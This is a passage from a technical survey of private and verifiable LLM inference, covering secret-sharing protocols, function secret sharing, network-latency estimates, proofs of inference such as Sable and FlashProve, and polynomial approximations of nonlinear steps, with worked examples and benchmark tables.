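That comparison is now out of date, because TurboFHE has since run THOR's method in 24.6 seconds on an A100. EncFormer's best time, with a faster library, is 126 seconds. Better GPU software could speed up the hybrid too, since sending messages takes only about 20 of those seconds. But on the slowest connection in the table, messages take about seven minutes, and faster GPUs wouldn't reduce that. The client also has to stay online and do its share of the computation throughout. For a hospital with an ordinary internet connection, pure FHE now looks like the better choice.

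### Three parties and an honest majority

With three parties, multiplication doesn't need Beaver triples. The usual method splits each secret into three pieces and gives each party two of them. Suppose x = 7 is split into 21, 34 and 52, and y = 5 into 43, 11 and 51, again modulo 100. Multiplying the sums of the pieces gives nine products, each of one piece of x and one piece of y. At least one party holds both pieces needed to compute each product.

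Party 1 has the first two pieces of each number. It computes 21 × 43 + 21 × 11 + 34 × 43, which is 96 modulo 100. The other two parties each add three products in the same way and get 80 and 59. The three results sum to 235, or 35 modulo 100. Each party then masks its result and sends it to a neighbour, so that each party again has two pieces, now of the product.

Any two parties together have all three pieces and can recover everything, so the method is secure only if at least two of the three parties are honest.

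PUMA, a 2023 system of this kind, was the first to run a 7-billion-parameter model under MPC, according to Zhou and colleagues. It took about five minutes per token for LLaMA-7B, so a 100-token answer would have taken more than eight hours. PUMA is now mainly of historical interest. Bel-0 takes 0.6 seconds per token under FHE, although on far more powerful hardware.

### Function secret sharing

Function secret sharing reduces the number of rounds by doing more work in advance. Suppose x is a number from 0 to 7 and two servers need to compute whether it is less than 4. Beforehand, a dealer picks a random mask r, say 3, and writes a table with the answer for every possible value of x + r modulo 8. The dealer splits each answer into two random-looking bits and gives one column of bits to each server.

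When the input arrives, the servers reveal x + r to each other, which is the only exchange the comparison needs. If x is 2, they both see 5, which reveals nothing about x because they don't know r. Each looks up row 5 in its own column, and the two bits combine to give "yes".

A table for 64-bit numbers would be too large to store. Function secret sharing compresses it into two short keys, one per server, whose length grows with the number of bits instead of the number of possible values. The servers can't reuse a key, because two numbers would then have the same mask, and subtracting one revealed value from the other would give the difference between the secrets.

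SIGMA uses such keys for the nonlinear steps of a transformer, with a separate protocol for each. FuseFSS, published in June 2026, replaces these protocols with a single design. It divides a function such as GELU into intervals and approximates it with a simple polynomial on each. The servers use one set of keys for all the comparisons and another to obtain shares of the right polynomial's coefficients without learning the interval. They then evaluate the polynomial with Beaver triples.

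*FuseFSS* reports these results for single inputs. GPT-Neo is an open model of the same type as GPT-2.

| Model and prompt | System | Online time | Sent online, per server | Key generation | Key size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 128 tokens | SIGMA | 1.61 s | 1.06 GB | 1.32 s | 18.1 GB |
| BERT-base, 128 tokens | FuseFSS | 1.15 s | 0.89 GB | 1.08 s | 13.7 GB |
| GPT-Neo, 128 tokens | SIGMA | 6.33 s | 4.33 GB | 5.42 s | 81.8 GB |
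| GPT-Neo, 128 tokens | FuseFSS | 5.12 s | 3.92 GB | 4.35 s | 65.7 GB |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 64 tokens | SIGMA | 12.5 s | – | 7.3 s | 175 GB |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 64 tokens | FuseFSS | 10.6 s | – | 6.6 s | 160 GB |

FuseFSS is 1.4 times as fast as SIGMA for BERT-base but only 1.17 times as fast for Llama. It speeds up the nonlinear steps but not the matrix products, which take a larger share of the time in a bigger model. For BERT-base, the time for GELU fell from 212 to 43 milliseconds, and the time for the exponentials and divisions in softmax fell from 223 to 49 milliseconds. Finding the largest score takes almost as long as before and is now the slowest part of softmax.

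The keys are the main obstacle to using these systems. The dealer can generate Llama's keys in 6.6 seconds, but sending all 160 GB of them over a 1 GB/s connection takes 160 seconds, about 15 times as long as the online phase. The servers need new keys for every prompt. A service can send keys overnight and answer quickly the next day, but only until the keys run out.

Huang and colleagues simulated that situation with SIGMA's predecessor, Orca, and a small image classifier. Over a slow link, Orca processed about six images per second while it had keys and 0.4 once they ran out. When the servers had too little room to store keys, some jobs waited more than 300 seconds. In one BERT-base test with SIGMA, reading the keys from a 1 GB/s disk instead of memory added 47% to the online time.

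The online times also depend on who knows the weights. *FuseFSS* treats the model as public unless stated otherwise, although its method also works with secret-shared weights. A provider with a proprietary model would need to secret-share its weights between the servers or trust the other server's operator with them.

### Working out the network time

The 1.15 seconds for BERT-base is for two GPUs that apparently sit in the same machine, where communication takes only 0.13 seconds. *FuseFSS* also gives a formula for other networks:

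time = computation + 2 × bytes sent per server / bandwidth + rounds × round-trip time

The factor of two covers sending and receiving. The projected times imply about 1,116 rounds. The last column below applies the formula to a 1 GB/s link between distant data centres:

| | Local network | Nearby data centres | Distant data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | 1 GB/s | 400 MB/s | 1 GB/s |
| Round-trip time | 0.5 ms | 4 ms | 70 ms |
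| Computation | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Data transfer | 1.8 s | 4.5 s | 1.8 s |
| Waiting for messages | 0.6 s | 4.5 s | 78 s |
| Total | 3.4 s | 9.9 s | 81 s |

Even on a local network, the total is almost three times the headline figure. Between distant sites, nearly all the time is spent waiting, and more bandwidth would save at most 1.8 seconds.

The number of rounds SIGMA needs is uncertain. Huang and colleagues' times imply about 450, while *FuseFSS* implies about 1,130, perhaps because the two teams count or group messages differently. With 450 rounds, the network delay between distant sites would total about 32 seconds instead of 78.

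When the model generates text, this delay recurs for every token. SIGMA's figures imply roughly 40 to 90 rounds per BERT layer. If a Llama layer needs about as many, 32 layers would take 1,200 to 3,000 rounds per token. The servers would then wait 5 to 12 seconds for each token at a round-trip time of 4 milliseconds, or 1.5 to 3.5 minutes at 70 milliseconds.

Matching Bel-0's 0.6 seconds per token would require a round-trip time below 0.2 to 0.5 milliseconds, even if the computation took no time. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so the servers could be at most 20 to 50 kilometres apart.

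The hybrids need even more rounds. EncFormer takes 4.3 minutes longer to run BERT-base when the round-trip time rises from 4 to 80 milliseconds, which implies about 3,400 rounds.

### Reruns under common conditions

Two recent studies reran existing systems to make their results easier to compare. One of them, *SoK: Private Transformer-Based Model Inference* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), checked whether earlier results could be reproduced and remeasured representative systems under standard configurations. According to Das and colleagues, it classifies 61 frameworks and includes tests over wide-area networks. Chen and colleagues use their results to recommend protocols for different deployment settings.

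Huang and colleagues compared three approaches on the same type of GPU, an Nvidia A6000. They ran both MPC parties on one machine and calculated the network delay from the measured rounds and message sizes. These are their times in seconds for one 128-token input to BERT-base:

| Network | CrypTen, online | CrypTen, with preprocessing | SIGMA, online | SIGMA, with preprocessing | FHE (NEXUS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
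| Local, 50 GB/s | 5.2 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 5.9 | 149 |
| Local, 1 GB/s | 8.2 | 9.1 | 2.3 | 24 | 149 |
| Distant, 50 GB/s | 182 | 183 | 33 | 38 | 149 |
| Distant, 1 GB/s | 186 | 187 | 34 | 55 | 149 |
| Distant, 70 MB/s | 232 | 243 | 47 | 301 | 149 |

The distant sites have a round-trip time of 70 milliseconds. CrypTen is 35 times slower there than locally at the same bandwidth, because it needs about 2,500 rounds. SIGMA needs far fewer rounds, but its keys take a long time to send on the slowest link, where preprocessing adds 254 seconds. At 70 MB/s, that is enough time to send about 17.8 GB, which is close to the 18.1 GB of keys that *FuseFSS* reports for SIGMA, although the two studies disagree on the number of rounds.

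With preprocessing included, CrypTen is faster than SIGMA on both local networks and on the slowest link. SIGMA is the better choice when a user is waiting and the keys are already in place.

The FHE column is partly an estimate, because some of the model's layers didn't fit on the GPU, and it describes an older system. TurboFHE's 24.6 seconds on an A100 is shorter than any of the SIGMA times between distant sites, even without preprocessing. The A100 has more memory bandwidth than the A6000, so the comparison isn't exact, but FHE is no longer clearly slower than MPC when the servers are far apart. Huang and colleagues expect the balance to keep moving towards FHE, because processors improve faster than the delay on long connections.

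MPC has more of an advantage when there are many inputs. The parties can send the messages for a whole batch together, so 128 inputs need no more rounds than one. Over the fast link between distant sites, a batch of 128 raised throughput by a factor of 51 for CrypTen and 25 for SIGMA, or 6.4 for SIGMA when preprocessing is included. SIGMA then handles 0.75 inputs per second, so the batch takes nearly three minutes. That would be fast enough for a hospital to classify thousands of records overnight.

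### Security against parties that cheat

All the times above are for protocols that assume semi-honest parties. In these protocols, a malicious party could send a wrong number during a multiplication and change the result without anyone noticing.

One standard defence against a party altering its share is to attach a secret tag to every number. The tag is the number times a random key, and each party holds only a share of the key, so none of them knows it. Suppose the parties work modulo 101, the key is 9 and the number x is 7, so the tag is 63. If one party adds 1 to its share of x, x becomes 8, but the tag is still 63 when it should be 72. The party would have to guess the key to correct the tag, and the chance of that is one in 101 here and negligible with a large modulus.

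Tags roughly double the shared data and local arithmetic. The parties can check many tags together at the end, so the number of rounds rises only slightly. Systems that work modulo a power of two, as most neural-network protocols do, also need longer numbers for the tags to be secure. The preprocessing must be correct too, so without a trusted dealer the parties have to use up some triples to test others. If FuseFSS's keys only doubled in size, a 64-token prompt to Llama would need 320 GB of keys.

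Checking for cheating adds less overhead in three-party sharing, because each piece is held by two of the parties. When the parties reveal a number, each one can compare two copies of the piece it is missing. Mosformer is a three-party system with security against a malicious party, and Das and colleagues list it among the systems that have run both BERT-type models and models that generate text. Mosformer shows that transformers can be protected against cheating, but its speed is a poor guide to how much overhead the same protection would add to SIGMA or EncFormer, which use different protocols and arrangements of parties. Zhu and colleagues and *FuseFSS* both leave malicious security to future work.

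Detecting a cheat normally stops the computation. The data stay secret, but a dishonest server can still deny the hospital an answer.

### Who could run the servers

Two servers that belong to the same cloud provider offer little protection, since one administrator may have access to both. Huang and colleagues argue that independence is hard to guarantee when all the servers are in the same place, so they treat distant sites as the normal case. The fastest published times, however, are for servers in the same place.

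Function secret sharing needs a third independent party, the dealer, to generate the keys, unless the two servers generate them together with a further protocol. The dealer knows every mask and the servers see every masked value, so the dealer and either server could together recover the whole prompt. The user must therefore trust that neither server will collude with the dealer.

The most credible second party is the user's own organisation. If the hospital runs one of the servers, its record stays secret as long as that server is secure and no dealer colludes with the provider. But the hospital then needs a GPU server and a fast connection to the provider, and its server has to take part in every request. A hospital that can manage this could also consider running an open-weight model itself.

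Outside operators are more credible if they have different owners, administrators and legal jurisdictions. Two competing cloud companies or a company and a public health agency might qualify. Their data centres could still be in the same region, which would keep the round-trip time to a few milliseconds. They would need separate staff and software updates, because an attacker who compromised a shared supplier could reach both servers without the operators colluding.

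Organisations are less likely to collude if each has something of its own to protect. *Federated Inference* (Seo, Catak and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several organisations combine their models' predictions without showing each other the models or the input. The system splits every model into shares across several computing parties and assumes that collusion between them is limited. If hospitals ran those parties themselves, any hospital that colluded would put its own model at risk. An ordinary chatbot service doesn't have that safeguard, because the second operator is usually a contractor that the provider chooses and pays.

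## Proving that a model was run correctly: methods and measured cost

To check which model wrote its summary, the hospital needs a proof of inference. Two provers for large language models appeared in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which handles a model with 400 billion parameters. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) described a prover for models with about 32 billion. Both provers take tens of times as long as running the model without a proof.

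### From weights to proof

Systems of this kind work in five stages:

- The provider commits to the weights, once per model.
- It runs an exact integer version of the model on the prompt.
- It records the intermediate values and commits to those too.
- It proves the matrix products by a method called sumcheck, and the nonlinear steps and roundings by table lookup.
- It opens the commitments at random places, which ties the proof to the committed weights and values.

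The integer version is necessary because ordinary inference uses floating-point numbers, and the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. That order can change with the GPU, the software or the number of requests in a batch. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services give varying answers even at temperature 0, where the model should always choose its most probable token. A proof requires one correct output for each input, so the provider has to specify how every value is rounded and serve that version of the model to users.

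Solberg rounds the weights and inputs of each matrix product to integers from −127 to 127, and looks up exponentials, reciprocals and SiLU values in tables. Sable does its arithmetic modulo a prime of about 2.13 billion, because numbers of that size fit in one machine word. Two different integers can leave the same remainder, so a cheating prover could substitute one for the other. Solberg therefore proves that every quantity in the model stays small enough to rule this out. The longest dot products, for example, reach about 530 million.

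### Sumcheck on a 2-by-2 matrix product

Suppose matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The prover claims that the product AB is the matrix C with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Real systems use remainders modulo a prime, but ordinary integers are easier to follow.

The verifier first reduces C to one number. It picks two random numbers, say 3 for the rows and 5 for the columns. The two rows get the weights 1 − 3 = −2 and 3, so their weighted sum is (91, 106). The two columns get the weights 1 − 5 = −4 and 5, so the weighted sum of those two entries is −364 + 530 = 166.

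If C is correct, mixing the rows of A and the columns of B before multiplying must give the same number. The rows of A mix to (7, 8) and the columns of B mix to (10, 12), so the result is 7 × 10 + 8 × 12 = 166, which matches.

The prover now shows that this sum is right without making the verifier add it up. The line 7 + X equals 7 at X = 0 and 8 at X = 1, and the line 10 + 2X equals 10 and 12 at the same points. Their product is

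g(X) = (7 + X)(10 + 2X) = 70 + 24X + 2X²

The prover sends the three coefficients of g, and the verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 70 + 96 = 166. The verifier then picks another random number, say 4, and computes g(4) = 198, which should equal the product of the two lines at 4, 11 × 18. The 11 and 18 are random mixes of all the entries of A and B, respectively. The prover supplies both values, and the rest of the proof confirms them.

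If the prover had claimed 51 instead of 50 for the last entry of C, the mix would be 181, and the prover would need a different polynomial, such as 70 + 39X + 2X². At X = 4 that polynomial gives 258, while the true mixes of A and B still give 198. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, and Sable draws these random numbers from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, so a false claim has almost no chance of passing the check.

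This saves no work for a 2-by-2 product, but it does for large matrices. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes 69 billion multiplications. Sumcheck takes 12 rounds, each of which halves the number of terms in the sum, and the verifier does only a few operations per round. The prover does little extra work, since mixing the rows and columns takes about 34 million multiplications.

The proof works backwards through the model, from the answer to the prompt. Each step turns a claim about its output into a claim about its inputs, which are the outputs of the step before. The verifier knows the prompt and the answer, so it can check claims about them directly. The remaining claims concern the weights and the recorded values, and the prover settles those by opening the commitments.

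### Lookups and commitments

For the table lookups, Sable uses a method called LogUp, which checks them all with one equation between sums of fractions. Suppose a table contains 1, 4 and 9, and the prover looked up 4, 4 and 9. Then for any Z,

1/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 9) = 0/(Z − 1) + 2/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 9)

The left side has one fraction per lookup, and the right side has one per table entry, with the number of times that entry was looked up as its numerator. If the prover had used a 5, which is not in the table, no fraction on the right could match 1/(Z − 5), and the two sides would differ for almost every random Z. When the table holds input-output pairs, the prover first combines each pair into one number using random coefficients.

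Rounding needs lookups as well. To prove that 1,234 divided by 16 rounds to 77, the prover computes 1,234 + 8 − 16 × 77 = 10 and shows that the result is in a table of the numbers from 0 to 15. Matrix products need rounding before the next step, so the lookups add up to about 108 billion for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, or about 26 million per token.

With this many lookups, a prover could cheat by looking up the same wrong value 2.13 billion times. The numerators would then add up to the prime, which counts as zero, so the equation would still hold. Solberg prevents this by splitting the lookups into 103 groups, each too small for its numerators to add up to the prime.

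To make its commitments, Sable encodes each block of numbers with a Reed–Solomon code, which doubles its length, then hashes the result in small pieces and hashes those hashes together. The encodings of any two different blocks differ in at least half their positions, so a prover who changed one weight would have to change about half of the encoded block, and 153 random openings are enough to expose that.

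The verifier doesn't need to be online. The prover derives each random number by hashing everything it has produced so far, so it can't know the number before fixing its claims. The finished proof is a file that anyone can check later.

Lookups, commitments and the checks that link them take up almost all of the prover's time. The matrix products are easier to protect, as they are with encryption.

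### zkLLM, zkGPT and EZKL

EZKL, an open-source tool from 2023, converts a neural network into a circuit for a general-purpose proof system. This is convenient for small models, but proving matrix products this way takes more computation than with sumcheck.

zkLLM, published in 2024, combined sumcheck with table lookups and a separate protocol for attention. According to Solberg, it proved 2,048 tokens of Llama 2 13B in 803 seconds on an A100 GPU, after a one-time commitment that took 986 seconds. zkGPT followed in 2025 and proved GPT-2 in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core CPU. Its paper gives 15.8 seconds for zkLLM on the same model, but not the number of tokens, so readers can't convert either time into a speed.

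Some descriptions of these early systems make them look far slower than they were. *TOPLOC* (2025), which proposes a check that needs less computation, estimates that a cryptographic proof for a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days to generate and 18 days to validate. Those times match 2,000 × 986 seconds and 2,000 × 803 seconds. In zkLLM, 986 seconds is the time for a one-time commitment and 803 seconds is the time to prove 2,048 tokens, but the estimate seems to treat them as the times to prove and check a single token. On zkLLM's figures, proving 2,000 tokens takes about 13 minutes.

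### Sable: 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds

Solberg ran Sable on a single Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 and timed it on three models:

| Model | Tokens in one proof | Proving time | Ratio to integer inference | Proof size | Check on one CPU core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 50 | 134.8 MiB | 19 s |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4 × 4,096 | 253 s | 45 | 239 MiB | 27 s |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | 398 s | 41 | 346 MiB | 40 s |
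| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 | 122 s | 53 | 165 MiB | 27 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | 85 s | 17 | 106 MiB | 20 s |

The times cover all layers and are averages of three runs. They exclude the weight commitment and about 24 minutes of compilation, which runs once on each new machine. One sequence of 16,384 tokens takes 1.57 times as long as four sequences of 4,096 tokens, because the number of attention scores grows with the square of the length.

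The ratios compare the proof with Solberg's software for serving the integer model. The ratio for 4,096 tokens is about 90 when the comparison is with the same model in 8-bit floating point, run with SGLang, a widely used serving program. The ratio of 17 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only part of its weights for each token, is misleadingly low because Solberg's software generates text slowly with that model. The proof takes 41 times as long as prefill alone.

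The ratio also depends on the length of the answer, which was only 16 tokens in these tests. The prover already has the whole answer, so it can process all the tokens in one pass, as in prefill. Its time therefore hardly depends on how many of them the model generated, whereas ordinary inference takes longer when more of them were generated. If 512 of the 4,096 tokens were the answer, a single user would wait about 20 seconds, judging by Solberg's serving speeds, and the proof would take less than five times as long. But in a batch of 32 users, the same request needs only about 2.3 seconds of GPU time, and the ratio is again about 40.

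A Sable proof covers every generated token, the rule for when to stop, and the random choice of tokens if the temperature is above 0. The client contributes to the random seed, so the server can't pick a favorable one. The chance that a false proof passes is about 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt, counting the extra computation that each attempt is designed to require.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals some of the stretched weights, and after about 19,000 proofs a client could work out all of them. The client also needs to see the full prompt, including any hidden instructions from the provider. Sable therefore currently suits only open-weight models.

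An auditor with a suitable GPU can check such models more simply by rerunning them. The integer model gives the same result every time, so the auditor can rerun the 4,096 tokens in under two seconds and compare the answers, whereas checking the proof takes 19 seconds. The proof is more useful to someone without a GPU, because rerunning the model takes about 133 trillion multiplications, which would occupy a CPU core for 22 minutes at 100 billion per second.

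### What exactness does to Sable's answers

Sable proves that the integer version of a model was run correctly, so its users get that version's answers. Solberg compared the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B with the 16-bit original and two common 8-bit versions on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Version | Perplexity | Same next token as the original | MMLU | GSM8K |
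|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 5.151 | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| 8-bit floating point | 5.186 | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| 8-bit integer (SmoothQuant) | 5.231 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| Sable's integer model | 5.580 | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |

Perplexity is 8.3% higher than the original model's, and the most probable next token is the same at 86.3% of positions, so a generated text would typically diverge from the original's after about seven tokens. Many of the changed tokens must be harmless, because the exam scores fall by only 1.4 and 0.6 points. Still, the loss of quality is clearly larger than for the usual 8-bit versions, so proving causes most of it.

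To find the cause of the perplexity gap, Solberg made one step at a time more precise. Using 12 bits instead of 8 for queries and keys removed 37% of the gap, while an exact softmax made no difference. The 12-bit version would take an estimated 1.3 times as long to prove at 4,096 tokens and 1.7 times as long at 16,384, because it adds work for every attention score.

The two Qwen3 models lose 1.4 to 1.7 points on each test. With Qwen3-32B, part of the loss on GSM8K came from a change in style. The integer model began 527 of its 1,319 answers with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 92 for the original, and both models are wrong more often when they begin this way. A provider should therefore test the integer version on its own tasks before serving it.

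Speed is less of an obstacle. For a single user, the integer model generates 27.5 tokens per second, slightly more than the 8-bit floating-point version. With 32 users it reaches 79% of that version's speed, but it takes 2.7 times as long to process their prompts.

### FlashProve: a 400-billion-parameter model

FlashProve works with Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta that has 400.7 billion parameters and uses 16.15 billion of them for each token. It uses weights that a third party compressed to 4 bits. Anthropic developed the system with cryptographers from several universities and companies, and gives the example of a routing service that secretly switches to another model to save money.

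According to Solberg, FlashProve processes about 111 tokens per second on one H100, but it proves answers much more slowly. It takes 223 seconds to process a batch of 24 windows of 1,024 tokens each. By default, each proof checks only one generated token, the most probable one after the window, so a batch checks 24 generated tokens. A 96-token answer would need four batches, or about 15 minutes.

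FlashProve has an optional setting that checks every token of a stored answer in one proof, but this test is looser than checking that each token was the most probable one. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling. It also can't detect when a provider cuts an answer short, because the beginning of a valid answer is also valid.

Unlike Sable, FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs are smaller, at about 18.8 MB per request. Its developers proved the protocol's soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but they only tested the program and did not prove it correct. One commitment to the weights can be used for at most 688,127 batches, a limit that a single GPU would reach in almost five years and a thousand GPUs in less than two days. Making the commitment takes 39 minutes.

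Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts FlashProve's proving time per GPU at 71 to 93 times the prefill time of an optimised service on eight H100s. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives a range of 70 to 95. Sable's ratio of about 90 is also against optimised software, so the two systems are close by this measure, although only FlashProve's figure includes the overhead of zero knowledge.

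Solberg also divides proving time by the number of parameters each token uses and by the number of tokens:

| System | Model | Tokens | GPU | Time | Picoseconds per parameter and token | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 13B | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | 30.2 | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | 0.56 | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 0.69 | No |
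| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 84.7 s | 6.27 | No |

Sable's gain over zkLLM comes partly from its GPU, which has 3.5 times as many cores as the A100. FlashProve also benefits from its short windows, because attention takes little work at 1,024 tokens.

FlashProve's integer model outputs a different token from the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. These rates are lower than Sable's 13.7%, but the models and texts differ. Anthropic ran no benchmarks such as MMLU.

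### Attestable

Attestable, a start-up, announced $20 million in seed funding on 11 August 2026 and said it had made zero-knowledge proofs of inference practical. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* reports two limits of the system that Attestable considers temporary: the context window is 16,000 tokens, and matrix products are quantised to integers. Attestable ran its benchmarks on a single H100 and labels them alpha results.

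If the proofs are zero-knowledge in the usual sense, they hide the weights from the client, but the provider still reads the prompt. Sable's results suggest that computing matrix products in integers can change many output tokens, so a customer should ask for scores on standard tests as well as proving times. noze cites a 2025 preprint that gives 150 seconds per token for Llama 3 8B on one CPU core but doesn't describe the experiment.

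### Why proving takes less work than encrypted computation

The fastest encrypted prefill reported by You et al. took 85.3 seconds for 128 tokens of Llama 3 8B on one RTX PRO 6000. On the same type of GPU, Sable takes 92.5 seconds to produce a proof for 32 times as many tokens and a model four times the size. Per parameter and token, the proof takes about 1/120 of the GPU time that the encrypted prefill does.

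The main reason is that the prover works on unencrypted data, so it can run the model at close to normal speed and then prove what happened. A number in a Sable proof takes 4 bytes, or 8 after stretching, while a number in a full-size CKKS ciphertext takes about 750 bytes. The proof handles an exponential with a table lookup, while CKKS needs a long polynomial and a bootstrap.

The prover also has the complete answer when it starts, so it can process all the tokens together and share the work on the weights across them. It can do this after the user has read the answer. Under FHE, the server must finish each encrypted token before starting the next, and the user waits for each one.

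### Cheaper checks for someone who has the weights

With TOPLOC, the provider sends a fingerprint of the model's activations along with the answer. The checker runs the same model over the prompt and answer and compares the fingerprints, allowing for small differences between GPUs. Checking is faster than generating the answer because the checker can process all the tokens in one pass. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 KB for a 1,000-token answer. *TOPLOC* reports that the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision in its tests, with no false alarms.

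Activation-DiFR is a similar method from researchers at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. It distinguishes a 4-bit compressed version of a model from the original almost perfectly after two output tokens and sends 25 to 75% less data than earlier methods.

A provider could still pass a check of activations alone by writing the answer with a small model and then running the advertised model once over the finished text. The activations would be genuine, but the provider would have avoided generating the text with the advertised model. Song calls this laundering. To catch it, the checker must also test whether the advertised model would have chosen those tokens.

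Both methods require the checker to have the weights and the unencrypted prompt, so a hospital that uses a closed model can't apply them itself. It could ask an auditor to apply them, but it would have to trust the auditor to do the work honestly. *VeriLLM* (2025) presents a design for networks of independent operators. The design assumes that at least one checker is honest and reduces checking to about 1% of the work of inference. The paper also warns that checkers who are paid to repeat a computation have an incentive to skip it.

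### Opening a few activations at random

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to all the activations but opens only a few. The verifier picks a random output and checks that its value follows from the weights and activations that feed into it. It then picks one of those activations at random, checks it the same way, and repeats this until it reaches the input. Proving takes milliseconds instead of minutes.

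An initial version of the method checked single activations anywhere in the network, but it often missed false outputs because the discrepancies were mostly in the late layers. Checking activations along a path through the network solves that problem and also ties the output to the real input. In tests with a small image classifier and Llama 2 7B, the path check always detected a model that behaved very differently. Attempts to forge activations, for example by gradient descent, failed.

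These results are experimental, and the guarantee covers only models whose outputs differ substantially from the correct model's. Small changes are much harder to catch. If a provider altered 1% of the values in one layer and computed everything else correctly, a single path would usually have about a 1% chance of hitting an altered value. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 paths. The method suits repeated audits with penalties, because a provider that keeps cheating will probably be caught eventually. It also reveals activations and weights, so it isn't zero-knowledge.

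### Proving a random sample of the computation

Some systems combine sampling with full proofs. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves individual layers and reports tests on GPT-2, a 1.1-billion-parameter Llama model and Llama 2 70B. Most of the timings, including the one for the 70B model, come from single runs. If a verifier asks for proofs of 8 of that model's 80 layers, it can easily catch a swap of the entire model but will miss a change to one layer 90% of the time.

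Song's FlashProve-Next leaves the provider's floating-point model unchanged, proves random pieces of the computation and accepts small rounding differences in each. By default, it tolerates cheating on just under half the work. If a provider cheats on more than half, each sampled piece has at least an even chance of exposing it, so the chance that 105 samples all miss is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that retries 2⁶⁴ times has less than a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of success. FlashProve-Next takes 105 samples from each of three groups of operations, or 315 in total. Lowering the tolerance to 10% raises the total to 2,073 samples and requires about 6.6 times the proving work.

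That default is lenient, but it still covers common ways of saving money. Running every request on a cheaper model makes nearly all of the work wrong. Compressing the matrix products made 68% of their work wrong in Song's measurements. A provider that replaced 49% of the tokens in every answer would escape detection, although it would have to keep both models running.

Sampling hasn't yet made these proofs faster than Sable's. Song's prototype took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, even with only 153 samples and a weaker security target. Part of the argument that this version is zero-knowledge is also unfinished. However, the proof is only 8 MiB, checking it takes about 10 milliseconds, and the provider doesn't have to replace its model with an integer version.

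| Check | What the checker needs | Reported cost | Cheating it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | Weights, prompt and a GPU | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, plus one pass through the model | An answer from a small model that the large one processes afterwards |
| Anchuri and colleagues | Commitment to the weights, opened activations | Milliseconds to prove | Small or local changes; models that behave similarly |
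| *Seal, Then Sample* | Commitment and proofs of some layers | Depends on the number of layers | Changes to layers outside the sample |
| FlashProve-Next | Commitment and proof | 450 GPU-seconds for a 0.6-billion-parameter model | By default, cheating on just under half the work or tokens |
| Sable | Commitment, full prompt and proof | 92.5 GPU-seconds for 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model | None in the integer model, except with negligible probability |

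## Replacing softmax, normalisation and activations: what it does to the answers

Sable's integer model changes about one token in seven because it rounds its numbers. FHE and MPC systems mostly change a model by replacing its nonlinear steps with functions that are easier to compute on protected data. Good replacements have little effect on answers to ordinary text, but they can fail completely when a number inside the network falls outside the range the designers expected.

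### Polynomials, degree and depth

Under CKKS, the usual replacement for an exponential or an activation function is a polynomial that stays close to it over a chosen interval. The minimax polynomial is the one with the smallest worst-case error. For a function f, an interval I and polynomials p of degree at most d, that error is

E(d) = min over p of (max over x in I of |f(x) − p(x)|)

For example, the best straight-line approximation to x² between 0 and 1 is x − 1/8, which is off by 1/8 at both ends and in the middle. Between 0 and 2, an interval twice as wide, the best line is 2x − 1/2 and the largest error is 1/2, four times as large.

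Designers find minimax polynomials with the Remez algorithm, which adjusts a polynomial until its largest errors are equal and alternate in sign. Chebyshev approximation is simpler but gives roughly twice the error, according to *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026). Both methods work well for smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU, but ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, needs a polynomial of much higher degree. For a small digit-recognition network with degree-119 polynomials, Kern and colleagues could guarantee an output error below 0.0004 with GELU, but only below 3 with ReLU.

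A polynomial of degree d takes log₂(d + 1) levels, rounded up, because each successive multiplication can at most double the degree, from x to x², x⁴ and x⁸. Degree 15 takes four levels and degree 127 takes seven. The number of ciphertext multiplications grows roughly with the square root of d.

Fan and colleagues give a formula for a degree that is high enough:

d = h × (C/τ)^(1/s)

Here h is half the width of the interval, τ is the permitted error, and C and s depend on how smooth the function is. At a fixed error, this degree grows in proportion to the width, so a very wide interval chosen as a safety margin requires much more computation. *Degree-Constrained Interval Optimization for Minimax Polynomial Approximation in Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) points out that, at a fixed degree, such an interval also makes the polynomial less accurate on the inputs that matter most.

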